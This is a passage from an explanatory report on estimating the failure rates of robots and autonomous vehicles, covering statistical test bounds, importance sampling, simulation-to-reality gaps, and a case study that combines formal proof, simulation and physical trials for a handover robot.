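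The runs must also be independent. If the engineers simulate 299 trips on only 30 different days, and failure depends on what is blocked that day, they have effectively made only 30 independent runs. If none of those runs fails, the engineers can conclude only that the failure rate is below 9.5%.

Finally, the software must stay the same. If the robot fails on run 200 and the engineers repair it, the 199 earlier passes belong to a different program, and the count starts again.

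Road tests rely on similar assumptions. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) examines how ISO 21448, a safety standard for driver assistance and automated driving, derives a test distance for automatic emergency braking. The statistical model used in that derivation assumes that dangerous events are independent and that their expected number is proportional to the distance driven.

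### Counting miles instead of runs

For cars, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did the calculation in 2016. Motor vehicle crashes in the United States had killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. They treated each mile as a run, with R = 1 − 0.0000000109 as the chance of completing it without a death. The confidence after n such miles is C = 1 − Rⁿ, so

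n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

This is the minimum, because it assumes that the cars never kill anyone. If their fatality rate were the same as that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 people would die. If they were 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it, which would take about 500 years. Reported injuries and crashes are more frequent, so their minimums are much lower, at 3.9 million and 1.6 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries before release, and listed simulation among the methods that could supplement it. Betschinske and colleagues later reviewed ways to reduce the required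 distance and found that none could fully replace road tests.

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the minimum distance needed to assess deaths. At the 2013 death rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, too few for a useful comparison. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes and does not report them separately.

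The results for injuries are much clearer. Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes in which someone was hurt, 82% fewer than the figure of about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less common. An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often, with 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 (Jacobs, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). The roads were not quite comparable, as half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% for human drivers.

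These miles show how the cars have performed since their release, but a check before deployment has to predict future performance. Waymo uses a separate safety review to judge whether each new software version is safe enough to release, and later uses the mileage to validate that review. The analysis combines all versions so far, so it gives an average for past software, not a rate for the next release. It excludes freeways, and none of the five metropolitan areas gets much snow. The record is still good prior evidence for a new version that differs little from the last and drives on similar streets.

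### Making rare failures common

Engineers can use a simulator to produce difficult situations on demand, but the share of those runs that fail is not the system's failure rate. In the fire-door example, a guided search found a violation on its 44th run, which is a rate of 2.3%, but only about one in 108 random combinations of closing time and energy use breaks the rule. If the door closes on one trip in 1,000, about one trip in 108,000 breaks the rule. Stanford AI Lab's introduction to black-box safety validation therefore treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating how often failures occur as separate tasks.

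Random sampling can estimate the failure rate, but it needs many runs when failures are rare. After n runs with failure rate p, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), so reducing the error to 10% requires about 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, that takes about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling needs far fewer. The engineers replace the real distribution P with another, Q, in which failures are common. They then divide each failure by how much more likely they have made it. In symbols, a failing run x counts as

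w(x) = P(x)/Q(x),

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs, including those that passed. Suppose Q raises the probability of failure from one in a million to one in a thousand, and every failure becomes 1,000 times more likely. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001. In 100,000 runs the engineers can expect 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.001 / 100,000, or one in a million. The relative error is again 10%, with a thousandth of the runs.

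Weights usually vary. The hospital's improved plan fails if at least two of the three legs are blocked, and each leg is blocked with probability 0.02. If the engineers raise this to 0.5, half of all runs fail:

| Legs blocked | Real probability | Probability in the tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | 0.001176 | 0.375 | 0.003136 |
| All three | 0.000008 | 0.125 | 0.000064 |

Multiplying each weight by its probability in the tests and adding the results gives 0.001184, the correct failure rate of about 0.12%. Reaching a relative error of 10% this way takes about 160 runs, compared with about 84,000 for random sampling.

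### When the sampling misses a kind of failure

Those 160 runs are enough only if blockages are the sole cause of failure. Suppose a wheel also drags on 0.2% of trips, using 50% more charge and leaving the robot with 13% or less at the dock. The true failure rate is then about 0.32%. If the engineers don't know about the drag and leave it out of the simulation, their estimate settles at 0.12% however many runs they make. The simulation breaks a condition stated in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations* (2019), that any failure possible in reality must also be possible in the tests.

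Meeting this condition does not guarantee a good estimate from a limited number of runs. If the simulator includes dragging wheels at their real rate, there is a 73% chance that none appears in 160 runs. The estimate is then about 0.12% again, and its calculated error looks small because the results contain no sign of the missing failures. But if a wheel drags in a run without blockages, that run has a weight of 7.5, because the engineers have made clear corridors much rarer in the simulator than in reality, and it raises the estimate to nearly 5%.

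The remedy is to make each kind of failure common in some of the runs, for example by raising the rate of blockages in half of them and of wheel faults in the other half. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that efficient estimates often need a distribution with several peaks like this. Engineers first have to know which kinds of failure exist. A search for failures can help identify them, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur.

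Long runs cause another difficulty. If the engineers change the probabilities at every time step, a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all the steps. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of almost 14,000, and a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports that existing methods do not scale to systems that make long sequences of decisions, and proposes one that adapts the sampling to the current state.

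*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) avoids such weights by approaching the failure in stages. The program keeps the runs with the lowest robustness values, restarts copies of them with new random events, and repeats this with lower and lower thresholds until runs violate the specification. If there are six thresholds and one run in ten gets past the threshold at each stage, the failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, but no stage has to produce anything rarer than one in ten. The method outperformed random and importance sampling on several traffic rules.

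### The Mcity assessment of Autoware

In October 2026, a group led from the University of Michigan published an assessment of the autopilot Autoware at Mcity, the university's test track for autonomous vehicles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests, one with selected hard cases and one that estimates a crash rate. *Part II* reports the results.

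The first resembles a driving test. It covers 14 skills with 783 cases, and the researchers ran each case three times. A single collision meant failing that skill. They graded cases by how hard the car would have to brake, accelerate or swerve compared with human drivers, left out the trivial and the impossible ones, and sampled the riskiest most densely. Autoware passed six skills:

| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
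|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 36 | 0% | pass |
| Following a car | 40 | 0% | pass |
| Car drifts over from the next lane | 36 | 0% | pass |
| Oncoming car drifts over | 51 | 71.2% | fail |
| Car turns left across the path | 99 | 55.6% | fail |
| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 2.6% | fail |
| Car turns right into the path | 72 | 2.8% | fail |
| Turning right | 37 | 32.4% | fail |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | fail |
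| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | pass |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | fail |
| Car enters the roundabout ahead | 74 | 45.9% | fail |
| Stopped car partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0% | pass |
| Traffic light | 40 | 0% | pass |

The researchers chose the cases for coverage and difficulty and did not reweight them, so the percentages are not crash rates. A pass also does not show that failure is very rare. Even if the 40 traffic-light cases were a random sample of real approaches, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 7.2%. Liu and colleagues reach higher confidence by assuming that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones.

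The second test estimates a crash rate from whole laps in simulated traffic. The simulated drivers have to crash about as often as real ones, so the researchers gave each a small chance of temporarily overlooking a nearby vehicle. They compared the frequency of each type of crash with real statistics and adjusted the rates of the underlying errors, by a factor of between 0.5 and 2 per round, until the simulated and real frequencies agreed closely. The simulated drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. Because the researchers tuned the errors to crash statistics, this agreement shows that the tuning worked, but it is weaker evidence that the traffic is realistic in other ways. They had no real data for comparison on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

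To make crashes common, a program identifies at each moment the vehicle most likely to hit the tested car and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more probable. The other vehicles behave normally, and the weights correct for the change. The program cannot predict how Autoware will react, so it uses a model of a human driver instead. If Autoware fails in situations that a human would handle easily, nothing in the program makes those situations more common, and the estimate may miss such failures for the same reason it missed the dragging wheel.

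After about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Unreported human crashes may explain some of the gap, but even if the records missed 60% of them, Autoware's rate would still be about 400 times the human rate. Importance sampling was hardly necessary for a rate this high, since random driving would give a 10% error after about 33,000 simulated miles, compared with about 33 million for a car as safe as a human driver.

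The laps also exposed faults that nobody was looking for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck. Its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car facing a red light, because its prediction module ignored traffic lights.

The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users in these laps, so the crash rate leaves out any crashes that errors in its perception would have caused.

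They then tested two real cars on the track. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 used its own sensors in two scenarios, one with a dummy car turning left across its path and one with a dummy child crossing away from a crosswalk. Both dummies moved on low robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all five cases in each scenario, and Autoware had failed both skills. Ten runs without a failure are very few, and even if they were a random sample, they would support only a failure rate below 26%. The researchers say the track tests demonstrate that the method works with real vehicles.

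The other car, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, was the only real vehicle on the track. It again received the exact positions of the simulated vehicles around it, and it had several kinds of virtual crash, consistent with the simulation. In one, a simulated car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it.

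## Whether simulated results hold in the real world

A failure rate estimated in simulation, however precise, may not match the physical system's failure rate. The difference between what a simulator predicts and what the physical system does is called the simulation-to-reality gap, and it has several sources. The hospital's simulator may give the robot's wheels more grip than a freshly mopped floor does, and its camera images may lack the glare of a polished corridor. Simulated visitors may always step aside, while real visitors sometimes stop to look at their phones. The robot's software may also react sooner in simulation because it runs on a faster computer than the robot's own.

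These differences matter only if they change the result of a test. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They point out that better simulated images may not change how a car drives, while a tiny timing error can change the result when the car only just brakes in time. Of those studies, 107 compared sensor data or perception, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Researchers therefore know much more about how simulated images differ from real ones than about how often the difference turns a pass into a failure.

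### Why the same test can give two results

Running the same simulated test twice can also give different results. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 standard scenarios ten times each in the CARLA simulator, always with the autopilot TransFuser++. In 96 of them (43.6%), the violations differed between runs. In one scenario, a car from the next lane sometimes got ahead of the autopilot's car and cut in, causing a severe collision that ended the test. In other runs it was still behind when it changed lanes, the collision was milder, and the autopilot finished its route. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator that they tested with a different driving program, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied.

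In 217 of the CARLA scenarios, repeated runs diverged within the first three sensor observations, which suggests the cause lies in the simulator's start-up. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect several general causes: parallel tasks that finish in varying order, rounding errors, and code that uses the computer's clock instead of simulated time. For a small wheeled robot, *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists message delays and the varying time the robot's neural network takes to run as possible causes. Small differences then grow as vehicles react to each other.

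Changing the simulator can change the result. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping program that failed on a road in two simulators but passed on the same road in a third.

Engineers should repeat each test and record how often it fails, but repetition cannot correct an error that is present in every run, such as a simulated floor with too much grip.

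### The GoMentum track tests

To measure the gap directly, engineers have to run the same tests in simulation and in the real world. An early example is *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which describes tests at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The team built a digital copy of part of the site for the LGSVL simulator. The test car, a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, had to turn right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated partway and walked on. Three numbers defined each case: how long the pedestrian waited before starting (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m), and how long they hesitated (1 to 3 seconds). The rule, G (distance > 2.5 m), required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart at all times.

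The researchers simulated 1,294 cases, and 2% broke the rule. They chose seven cases to test on a track, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to do about 25 runs.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
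| Safe, with safe cases all around | 2 | 5 | 0 |

When test cases that had been unsafe in simulation were run on the track, 62.5% of the runs were unsafe. Of the runs of cases that had been safe in simulation, 93.3% were safe. In one run, the car hit the dummy after Apollo failed to detect it for at least a second.

The percentages are shares of runs, and the first is based on only two cases. Even if the eight runs were independent, five unsafe runs would be consistent with a true unsafe rate anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

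The only failure among the safe cases was a near miss, in which the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. This case had the second-highest robustness value of the seven, so a large simulated margin did not ensure safety. The warning sign was that cases with similar timings had failed, so engineers should check neighbouring cases as well as the margin.

The track equipment caused some of the differences, because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. The researchers therefore used the actual timings from four track runs to simulate each run five more times. At the worst point, the simulated and real paths still differed by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while the repeated simulations differed from each other by about 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight slope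 badly. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulation was good enough to find useful track tests but not to give guarantees about the real car.

### What the two kinds of error cost

A *false alarm* is a failure that happens only in simulation. It may lead engineers to spend weeks looking for a fault the robot doesn't have, or to slow the robot down for no reason. *False confidence* arises when the robot passes in simulation but fails in reality. This is usually worse, because nobody looks for the fault until the robot is among people.

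A stricter pass mark reduces false confidence but causes more false alarms. To reject the case that led to the near miss, the GoMentum researchers would have had to raise their pass mark from 2.5 m to 5.85 m. They would then also have rejected three other cases, whose ten track runs were all safe.

Even when a simulated pass is usually right, most real failures can occur in cases that passed in simulation. In the GoMentum simulations, 98% of cases passed. If the track results applied to all cases, 1,000 real runs would include about 65 failures in cases that had passed in simulation and 12 or 13 in cases that had failed. The figure of 65 is probably too high, because two thirds of the track runs of passing cases used cases close to failing ones.

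Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both errors with a small-scale car on indoor tracks. They tested a neural network that steers directly from camera pictures and a modular program that finds obstacles with a depth sensor. Besides pure simulation, they tried the real car with simulated sensor data, and "mixed reality", which adds virtual objects to real sensor data. These are the failures in the tests where the results differed:

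| Test | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles at a bend, neural network | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles at a bend, modular program | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, neural network | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Using the real car made little difference as long as its sensor data were simulated, so perception mattered more than physics here. When the researchers gave the modular program the exact positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs in both simulation and reality. The number of runs is small, and a full-size car may behave differently. Still, the hospital could copy the mixed-reality method by driving its robot through empty corridors at night and adding virtual people to its camera images.

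### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A simulator that is wrong by a known amount is still useful, because engineers can subtract the error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. The engineers run n randomly chosen situations both in reality and in simulation, and simulate N more. With Yᵢ for the real result of paired trial i and fᵢ for the simulated one, the estimated real success rate is

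mean of the N extra simulated results + mean of (Yᵢ − fᵢ) over the n paired trials.

Suppose the hospital wants to know how often its robot gets through the main hallway during visiting hours without help. In 50 paired trials, the robot succeeds 70% of the time in reality and 80% in simulation, so the correction is −10 percentage points. It succeeds in 82% of 1,000 further simulations, so its estimated real success rate is 82 − 10 = 72%. This is higher than the 70% from the real trials because the robot did slightly worse in the 50 paired simulations than in the other 1,000, which suggests the real trials happened to include slightly harder situations.

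As with purely simulated runs, the paired trials must be a random sample of the situations the hospital cares about.

The simplest way to form a confidence interval is to calculate one for the correction and another for the extra simulations, then add their lower ends and their upper ends. If the correction lies between −20 and 0 points and the simulated success rate between 79% and 85%, the real rate lies between 59% and 85%. For 90% confidence overall, Badithela and colleagues allow a 9% chance of error for the correction and 1% for the simulations. Their main version puts all the trials into one list and calculates a single interval, which is usually narrower. Each entry in the list is a trial's simulated result. If the trial is paired, its entry also includes the difference Yᵢ − fᵢ multiplied by (n + N)/n, which is 21 in the example.

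More simulations cannot reduce the uncertainty in the correction, which depends on how often the real and simulated results disagree. The hospital's figures of 70% and 80% fit many levels of disagreement. With the usual normal approximation, the 95% margins are:

| Evidence | Margin |
|---|---|
| 50 real trials alone | ±12.7 points |
| With simulation, 5 of 50 pairs disagree | ±8.6 points |
| With simulation, 9 of 50 pairs disagree | ±11.7 points |
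| With simulation, 15 of 50 pairs disagree | ±15.1 points |

The estimate is as precise as one from 108 real trials if there are five disagreements, but with fifteen the hospital would be better off ignoring the simulator.

In the SureSim experiments, a robot arm had to pick up about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and the researchers used 60 paired trials at a time. For a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and SureSim needed over 25% fewer hardware trials to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. For π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, the correlation was 0.59, and SureSim needed over 20% fewer hardware trials.

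When the researchers left out the hardest of π₀'s four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. The simulator predicted which position was hard, but not the smaller differences in performance among the other three.

### Certificates that need no matched trials

Matched pairs can be hard to arrange. The hospital can start its robot from the same spot in both worlds, but it cannot make the same visitors walk past. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, avoid pairs altogether. Their certificate is a confidence interval for average performance, and they calculate it by betting against every possible value:

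1. Take a candidate success rate μ, say 90%, and start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each real trial, choose a stake λ. Afterwards, multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(y − μ), where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
3. If the wealth reaches 20, reject the candidate.
4. Do the same for all other candidates. The 95% interval runs from the lowest to the highest one that survives.

With λ = −2, a success multiplies the wealth by 0.8 and a failure multiplies it by 2.8. If the true success rate is 90%, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1, so the wealth does not grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the robot succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, the wealth reaches 0.8¹⁴ × 2.8⁶ ≈ 21.2, which rules out a 90% success rate.

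SureSim also calculates its intervals by betting. The new idea is to use a collection of simulators to set the stakes, giving more weight to those that have predicted the real results well so far. Only real results change the wealth, so a poor simulator can widen the interval but cannot invalidate it. The hospital can also check the interval after every trial and stop when it is narrow enough, whereas the zero-failure bound requires the number of runs to be fixed in advance.

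Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data and on three robots: a humanoid following joystick commands, a wheeled robot with an arm that had to find a target, and a four-legged robot struck by a swinging weight. The method's intervals were 51.6% narrower on average than those of nine other methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer. SureSim was not among the nine because it needs pairs and could be used only for the humanoid.

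Simulation accounts for only part of the benefit. For the wheeled and four-legged robots, the researchers had no matching simulator and used collections of artificial distributions with different means and variances. For the humanoid, three versions of a physics simulator performed about as well as much larger collections of artificial distributions, and narrowed the interval faster at the start.

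### Learned simulators

Building a conventional simulator of a hospital hallway takes a lot of work. A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recordings instead. It predicts the next camera pictures from the current ones and the robot's next action. The robot's policy uses the predicted pictures to choose another action, and the process repeats.

World models can compare policies well. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that its ranking of eight robot policies closely matched a leaderboard of real trials after only 100 hours of graphics-chip computing. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), six policies each attempted the same 90 real sessions, and the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. That world model received each policy's whole sequence of actions, so the test did not show how a policy behaves when it reacts to predicted images.

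Simulated success rates can also correlate highly with real ones and still have a large bias. If a world model added 15 points to every policy's success rate, the correlation would still be perfect. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested made the tasks look easier than they were, although the paper had only five real trials per policy and task. *DreamTrue* (2026) found one reason for such errors: after a failed grasp, other world models often generated a video of the robot completing the task. But a world model that *PrimeSim* (2026) used for comparison underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. *DreamTrue* and *PrimeSim* both checked predictions against a conventional simulator, so their results don't measure how far that simulator differs from reality.

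Simulation can even rank policies in the wrong order. In *Compression Forcing* (2026), a partly trained policy scored higher than the fully trained version in one of three world models, but the fully trained version performed better in the real world.

Predicting a single attempt is harder than predicting an average, in which errors can cancel out. The best world model in *WorldLine* (2026) correctly predicted the outcome of 74% of individual attempts. A hospital checking one delivery plan needs a prediction for a single attempt, and a 26% error rate is far too high for that.

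Long tasks are even harder to predict, because each predicted image becomes part of the input for the next and small errors build up. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 324,000 generated video segments, joined into longer episodes, with real robot runs. Over 40 seconds, the viewpoint drifted in videos from general-purpose models, and objects changed into other objects. The hospital robot's delivery takes 13 minutes, nearly 20 times as long. Some common measures of video quality were also misleading, because a video in which nothing moves scores well for stability.

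OmniDreams combines the two kinds of simulator for driving. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a world model generates the sensor data, while a conventional simulator handles traffic and physics. The conventional simulator therefore determines the vehicles' positions, but the world model's images can still be wrong.

Paired real trials could correct a world model's bias as they could any other simulator's, and Badithela and colleagues suggest measuring how well the simulated and real results agree. The correction would apply only to the policy tested in those trials. A new policy may reach situations that the world model predicts badly, or succeed in simulation by exploiting one of the model's errors, so the hospital would need new paired trials whenever it substantially changed the robot's software.

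## Comparing proof and testing on one task, combining them and deciding to deploy

The most direct way to compare proof with testing is to use both on the same task. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) applies both, along with physical trials, to a robot that hands an object to a person.

The robot, BERT 2, is a humanoid upper body for research on how people and robots work together. It picks up an object, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies, looks at the object and pulls on it gently. BERT 2 then uses its sensors to check whether the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. It lets go only if all three checks succeed in time. The researchers required at least 95% of handovers to succeed for use in a factory, and at least 60% for use in a research laboratory.

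### Three answers to the same question

They first wrote a formal model of about 300 lines for the probabilistic model checker PRISM. In this model the person always behaved correctly, and each sensor was right 95% of the time, a figure they had guessed. PRISM calculated a 99.9995% chance of success.

Next, they ran the robot's own control code in a simulator with a physics engine and a simulated person. Only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, because the object kept falling from the robot's hand. Nobody had considered this when building the formal model.

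Before inviting volunteers, the researchers had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times, and it dropped the object three times. Ten volunteers then practised, and each attempted ten handovers. Of these 100 handovers, 88 succeeded. The robot dropped the object in two of the failures and did not detect the person pulling in seven. In the other three, its motion-tracking system lost track of the object, so the robot did not register the person's hand.

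Both models had been wrong in more than one way. The simulator used placeholder values for physical properties such as the object's weight, so it produced far too many drops. It also produced none of the sensor errors. The formal model included no drops. It also let the robot read its sensors repeatedly for up to 100 seconds, with a fresh chance of success each time, so handovers almost never failed. In reality, the pressure sensor missed people who pulled too gently, and someone who pulls too gently at first will probably keep doing so.

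The researchers gave the simulator more realistic physical values and made its tracking system misplace the object in 3.1% of readings. They also lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1, by trial and error, until the failure rate was close to that of the volunteers. In the corrected simulator, 439 of 500 handovers (87.8%) succeeded, and one failed because the control software crashed. They then corrected the formal model step by step:

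| Change to the formal model | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9995% |
| Measured sensor error rates replace the guesses | 99.9995% |
| Each sensor gives one result per handover | 90.0% |
| The robot drops the object in 2% of handovers | 88.2% |
| The control software crashes in 0.2% of handovers | 88.0% |

### What the agreement shows

The three final figures were 88.0%, 87.8% and 88.0%, but only the physical trials produced theirs independently. PRISM's figure is simply the product of four success rates, three measured in the trials and one in the simulator:

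0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880.

That result could hardly have been different. The simulator's overall figure is also closer to the trials than its separate figures are. It had fewer drops than the trials (1.6% against 2.0%) and fewer missed pulls (6.5% against 7.1%), but more tracking errors (4.2% against 3.1%), and these differences largely cancelled out. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the overall match makes the simulator look slightly more accurate than it is.

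The reported average of the three figures is 87.9% ± 0.1%. That margin shows how closely the figures agree, not the uncertainty in the robot's success rate. With 88 successes in 100 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 94%, even if the trials were independent.

The trials alone show that the robot failed the 95% requirement, because a robot that met it would have had less than a 1% chance of failing 12 or more times in 100. Webster and colleagues accept that the trials would have given a similar success rate without the other methods, but argue that the agreement between the methods increases confidence in that rate. The agreement increases confidence only slightly, by showing that the known causes account for all the failures.

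Correctly predicting results that the researchers had not used for tuning would be much better evidence. They could have tuned the simulator on five volunteers and predicted the results of the other five. The study does contain one such comparison, for another requirement, that the robot start at restricted speed. The robot broke this rule in 63 of 500 simulated runs (12.6%) and 20 of 98 physical runs (20.4%). (The paper's text gives 78 physical violations, but its table shows that 78 is the number of passes.) The simulator reproduced the fault without tuning, although it may have underestimated how often the fault happens.

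The early disagreements were more useful than the final agreement. The simulator exposed a kind of failure that the formal model did not include, and the researchers learned from the conflict between 0% and 20% what to measure before they spent time on volunteers.

The corrected formal model also helps engineers plan repairs. If the robot never missed a pull, its success rate would rise to 94.8%, just short of the factory requirement. Preventing the crash as well would bring it to 95.0%, which meets the requirement with no margin, so the engineers would also have to improve the grip or the tracking.

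### The crash and the rules that were hard to check

The crash happened when the control code timed out while trying to connect to the program that plans the arm's movements, and the code had no instructions for that case. If this happens in 0.2% of handovers, 100 physical trials have only an 18% chance of revealing it, and 500 simulated runs still have a 37% chance of missing it. The original formal model could not have revealed it because the model did not include crashes. The crash may have occurred only because the simulation overloaded the computer, but the researchers added it to the formal model as a precaution.

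The formal model contained no distances or speeds, so it could not express three of the requirements. These are the results for five of the rules, with the number of passes out of the runs in which the rule applied:

| Rule | Formal model | Simulation | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person is not ready, do not hand over | always holds | 53 of 53 | never applied |
| If the person is ready, hand over | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
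| Do not close the hand when the person is too close | not expressible | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
| Start at restricted speed | not expressible | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Within 10 cm of a person, move the hand slower than 250 mm/s | not expressible | never applied | 90 of 90 |

The second rule got a perfect score in simulation because of its wording. The program that checked the runs treated the person as ready only if all the sensors reported that the person was ready, so it could not count a sensor error as a violation. In the physical trials, the researchers judged readiness by watching the person.

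None of the three methods really tested the first rule, although it looks safe. In the formal model, the simulation and the trials with volunteers, the person was always ready at the moment of handover. The 53 simulated cases match the number of sensor errors (32 missed pulls and 21 tracking errors), so they appear to be runs in which the sensors wrongly reported that a ready person wasn't ready. Nobody checked what BERT 2 does when a person reaches for the object and then looks away.

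### Trying to refute a proof with tests

Webster and colleagues treat two results as corroborating each other when they agree. In *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022), Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues prefer a stricter meaning from the philosopher Karl Popper, in which a test corroborates a claim if it was a failed attempt to refute it. They propose running simulations at the limits of a proof's assumptions and starting conditions, and in situations where proofs of separate rules call for different actions. The paper sets out a plan and has no experiments yet.

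For example, suppose the hospital applies the theorem about avoiding obstacles and assumes that people walk at up to 1 m/s. If a simulated person approaches at exactly 1 m/s and the moving robot hits them, then either another assumption is false or the robot's code does not follow the program in the theorem. Tests at 1.5 m/s show how much protection remains at a speed the theorem doesn't cover.

Rules can conflict when engineers prove each one in a separate model. They might prove in one model that the robot always stops for a person ahead, and in another that it never stops in a fire doorway. If neither model includes the other's situation, both proofs can be correct, yet the robot cannot obey both rules when someone steps out just beyond the door. A simulation that checks both rules at once can expose the conflict.

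Engineers should also base the proof and the tests on separate models. Webster and colleagues point out that if both use the same formal model, an error in it can affect both results.

### A working order

For the hospital robot, the checks fit together in this order:

1. **Validate the plan.** With a starting charge of 61%, the robot returns with 27%, and every action is possible.
2. **Prove the constraints that the model can express.** The battery rule holds if the robot uses up to 20% more energy than predicted. The engineers also write down what the proof assumes, including that the robot follows its planned route.
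3. **Turn each assumption into a test.** Some runs use exactly 20% more energy and others use more. Further runs force the robot off its route, for example by closing the fire door on its way home.
4. **Search for failures.** The search can combine conditions that earlier tests varied separately. If the door closes just before the robot reaches it, turning back uses 5 more points. With 20% extra energy use on the whole trip, the robot finishes with 61 − 1.2 × 39 = 14.2%, which breaks the rule.
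5. **Estimate rates.** The engineers draw door closures and energy use as often as they occur in the hospital, and calculate how many trips end below 20%.
6. **Run a few physical trials.** The first ones measure the figures that matter most, such as the energy used on each leg. Later ones repeat simulated trips to see whether the results match.
7. **Correct the models and repeat the affected steps.** Once the model includes turning back, the proof requires a starting charge of at least 66.8%. The hospital sets it to 67%.

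The early steps take little computing time and can save physical trials, but Webster and colleagues leave the order open because any result can change what engineers should do next. In their study, the formal model needed information that only the simulator and the real robot could provide. The hospital should also consider a short physical test early on if one uncertain number affects everything else, as the grip did for BERT 2.

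Engineers may run out of time before the results agree. Webster and colleagues suggest that if three methods put a system's reliability at 92%, 93% and 98%, the engineers can at least claim 92%. Using the lowest figure is cautious only if one of the methods includes every important kind of failure. If all three omit wet floors, for example, the true reliability could be below 92%.

The choice of method depends on the question:

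| Question | Method | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this plan possible, and does it obey the rules if everything goes as predicted? | Plan validation | Usually under a second | A wrong figure in the model, such as energy use |
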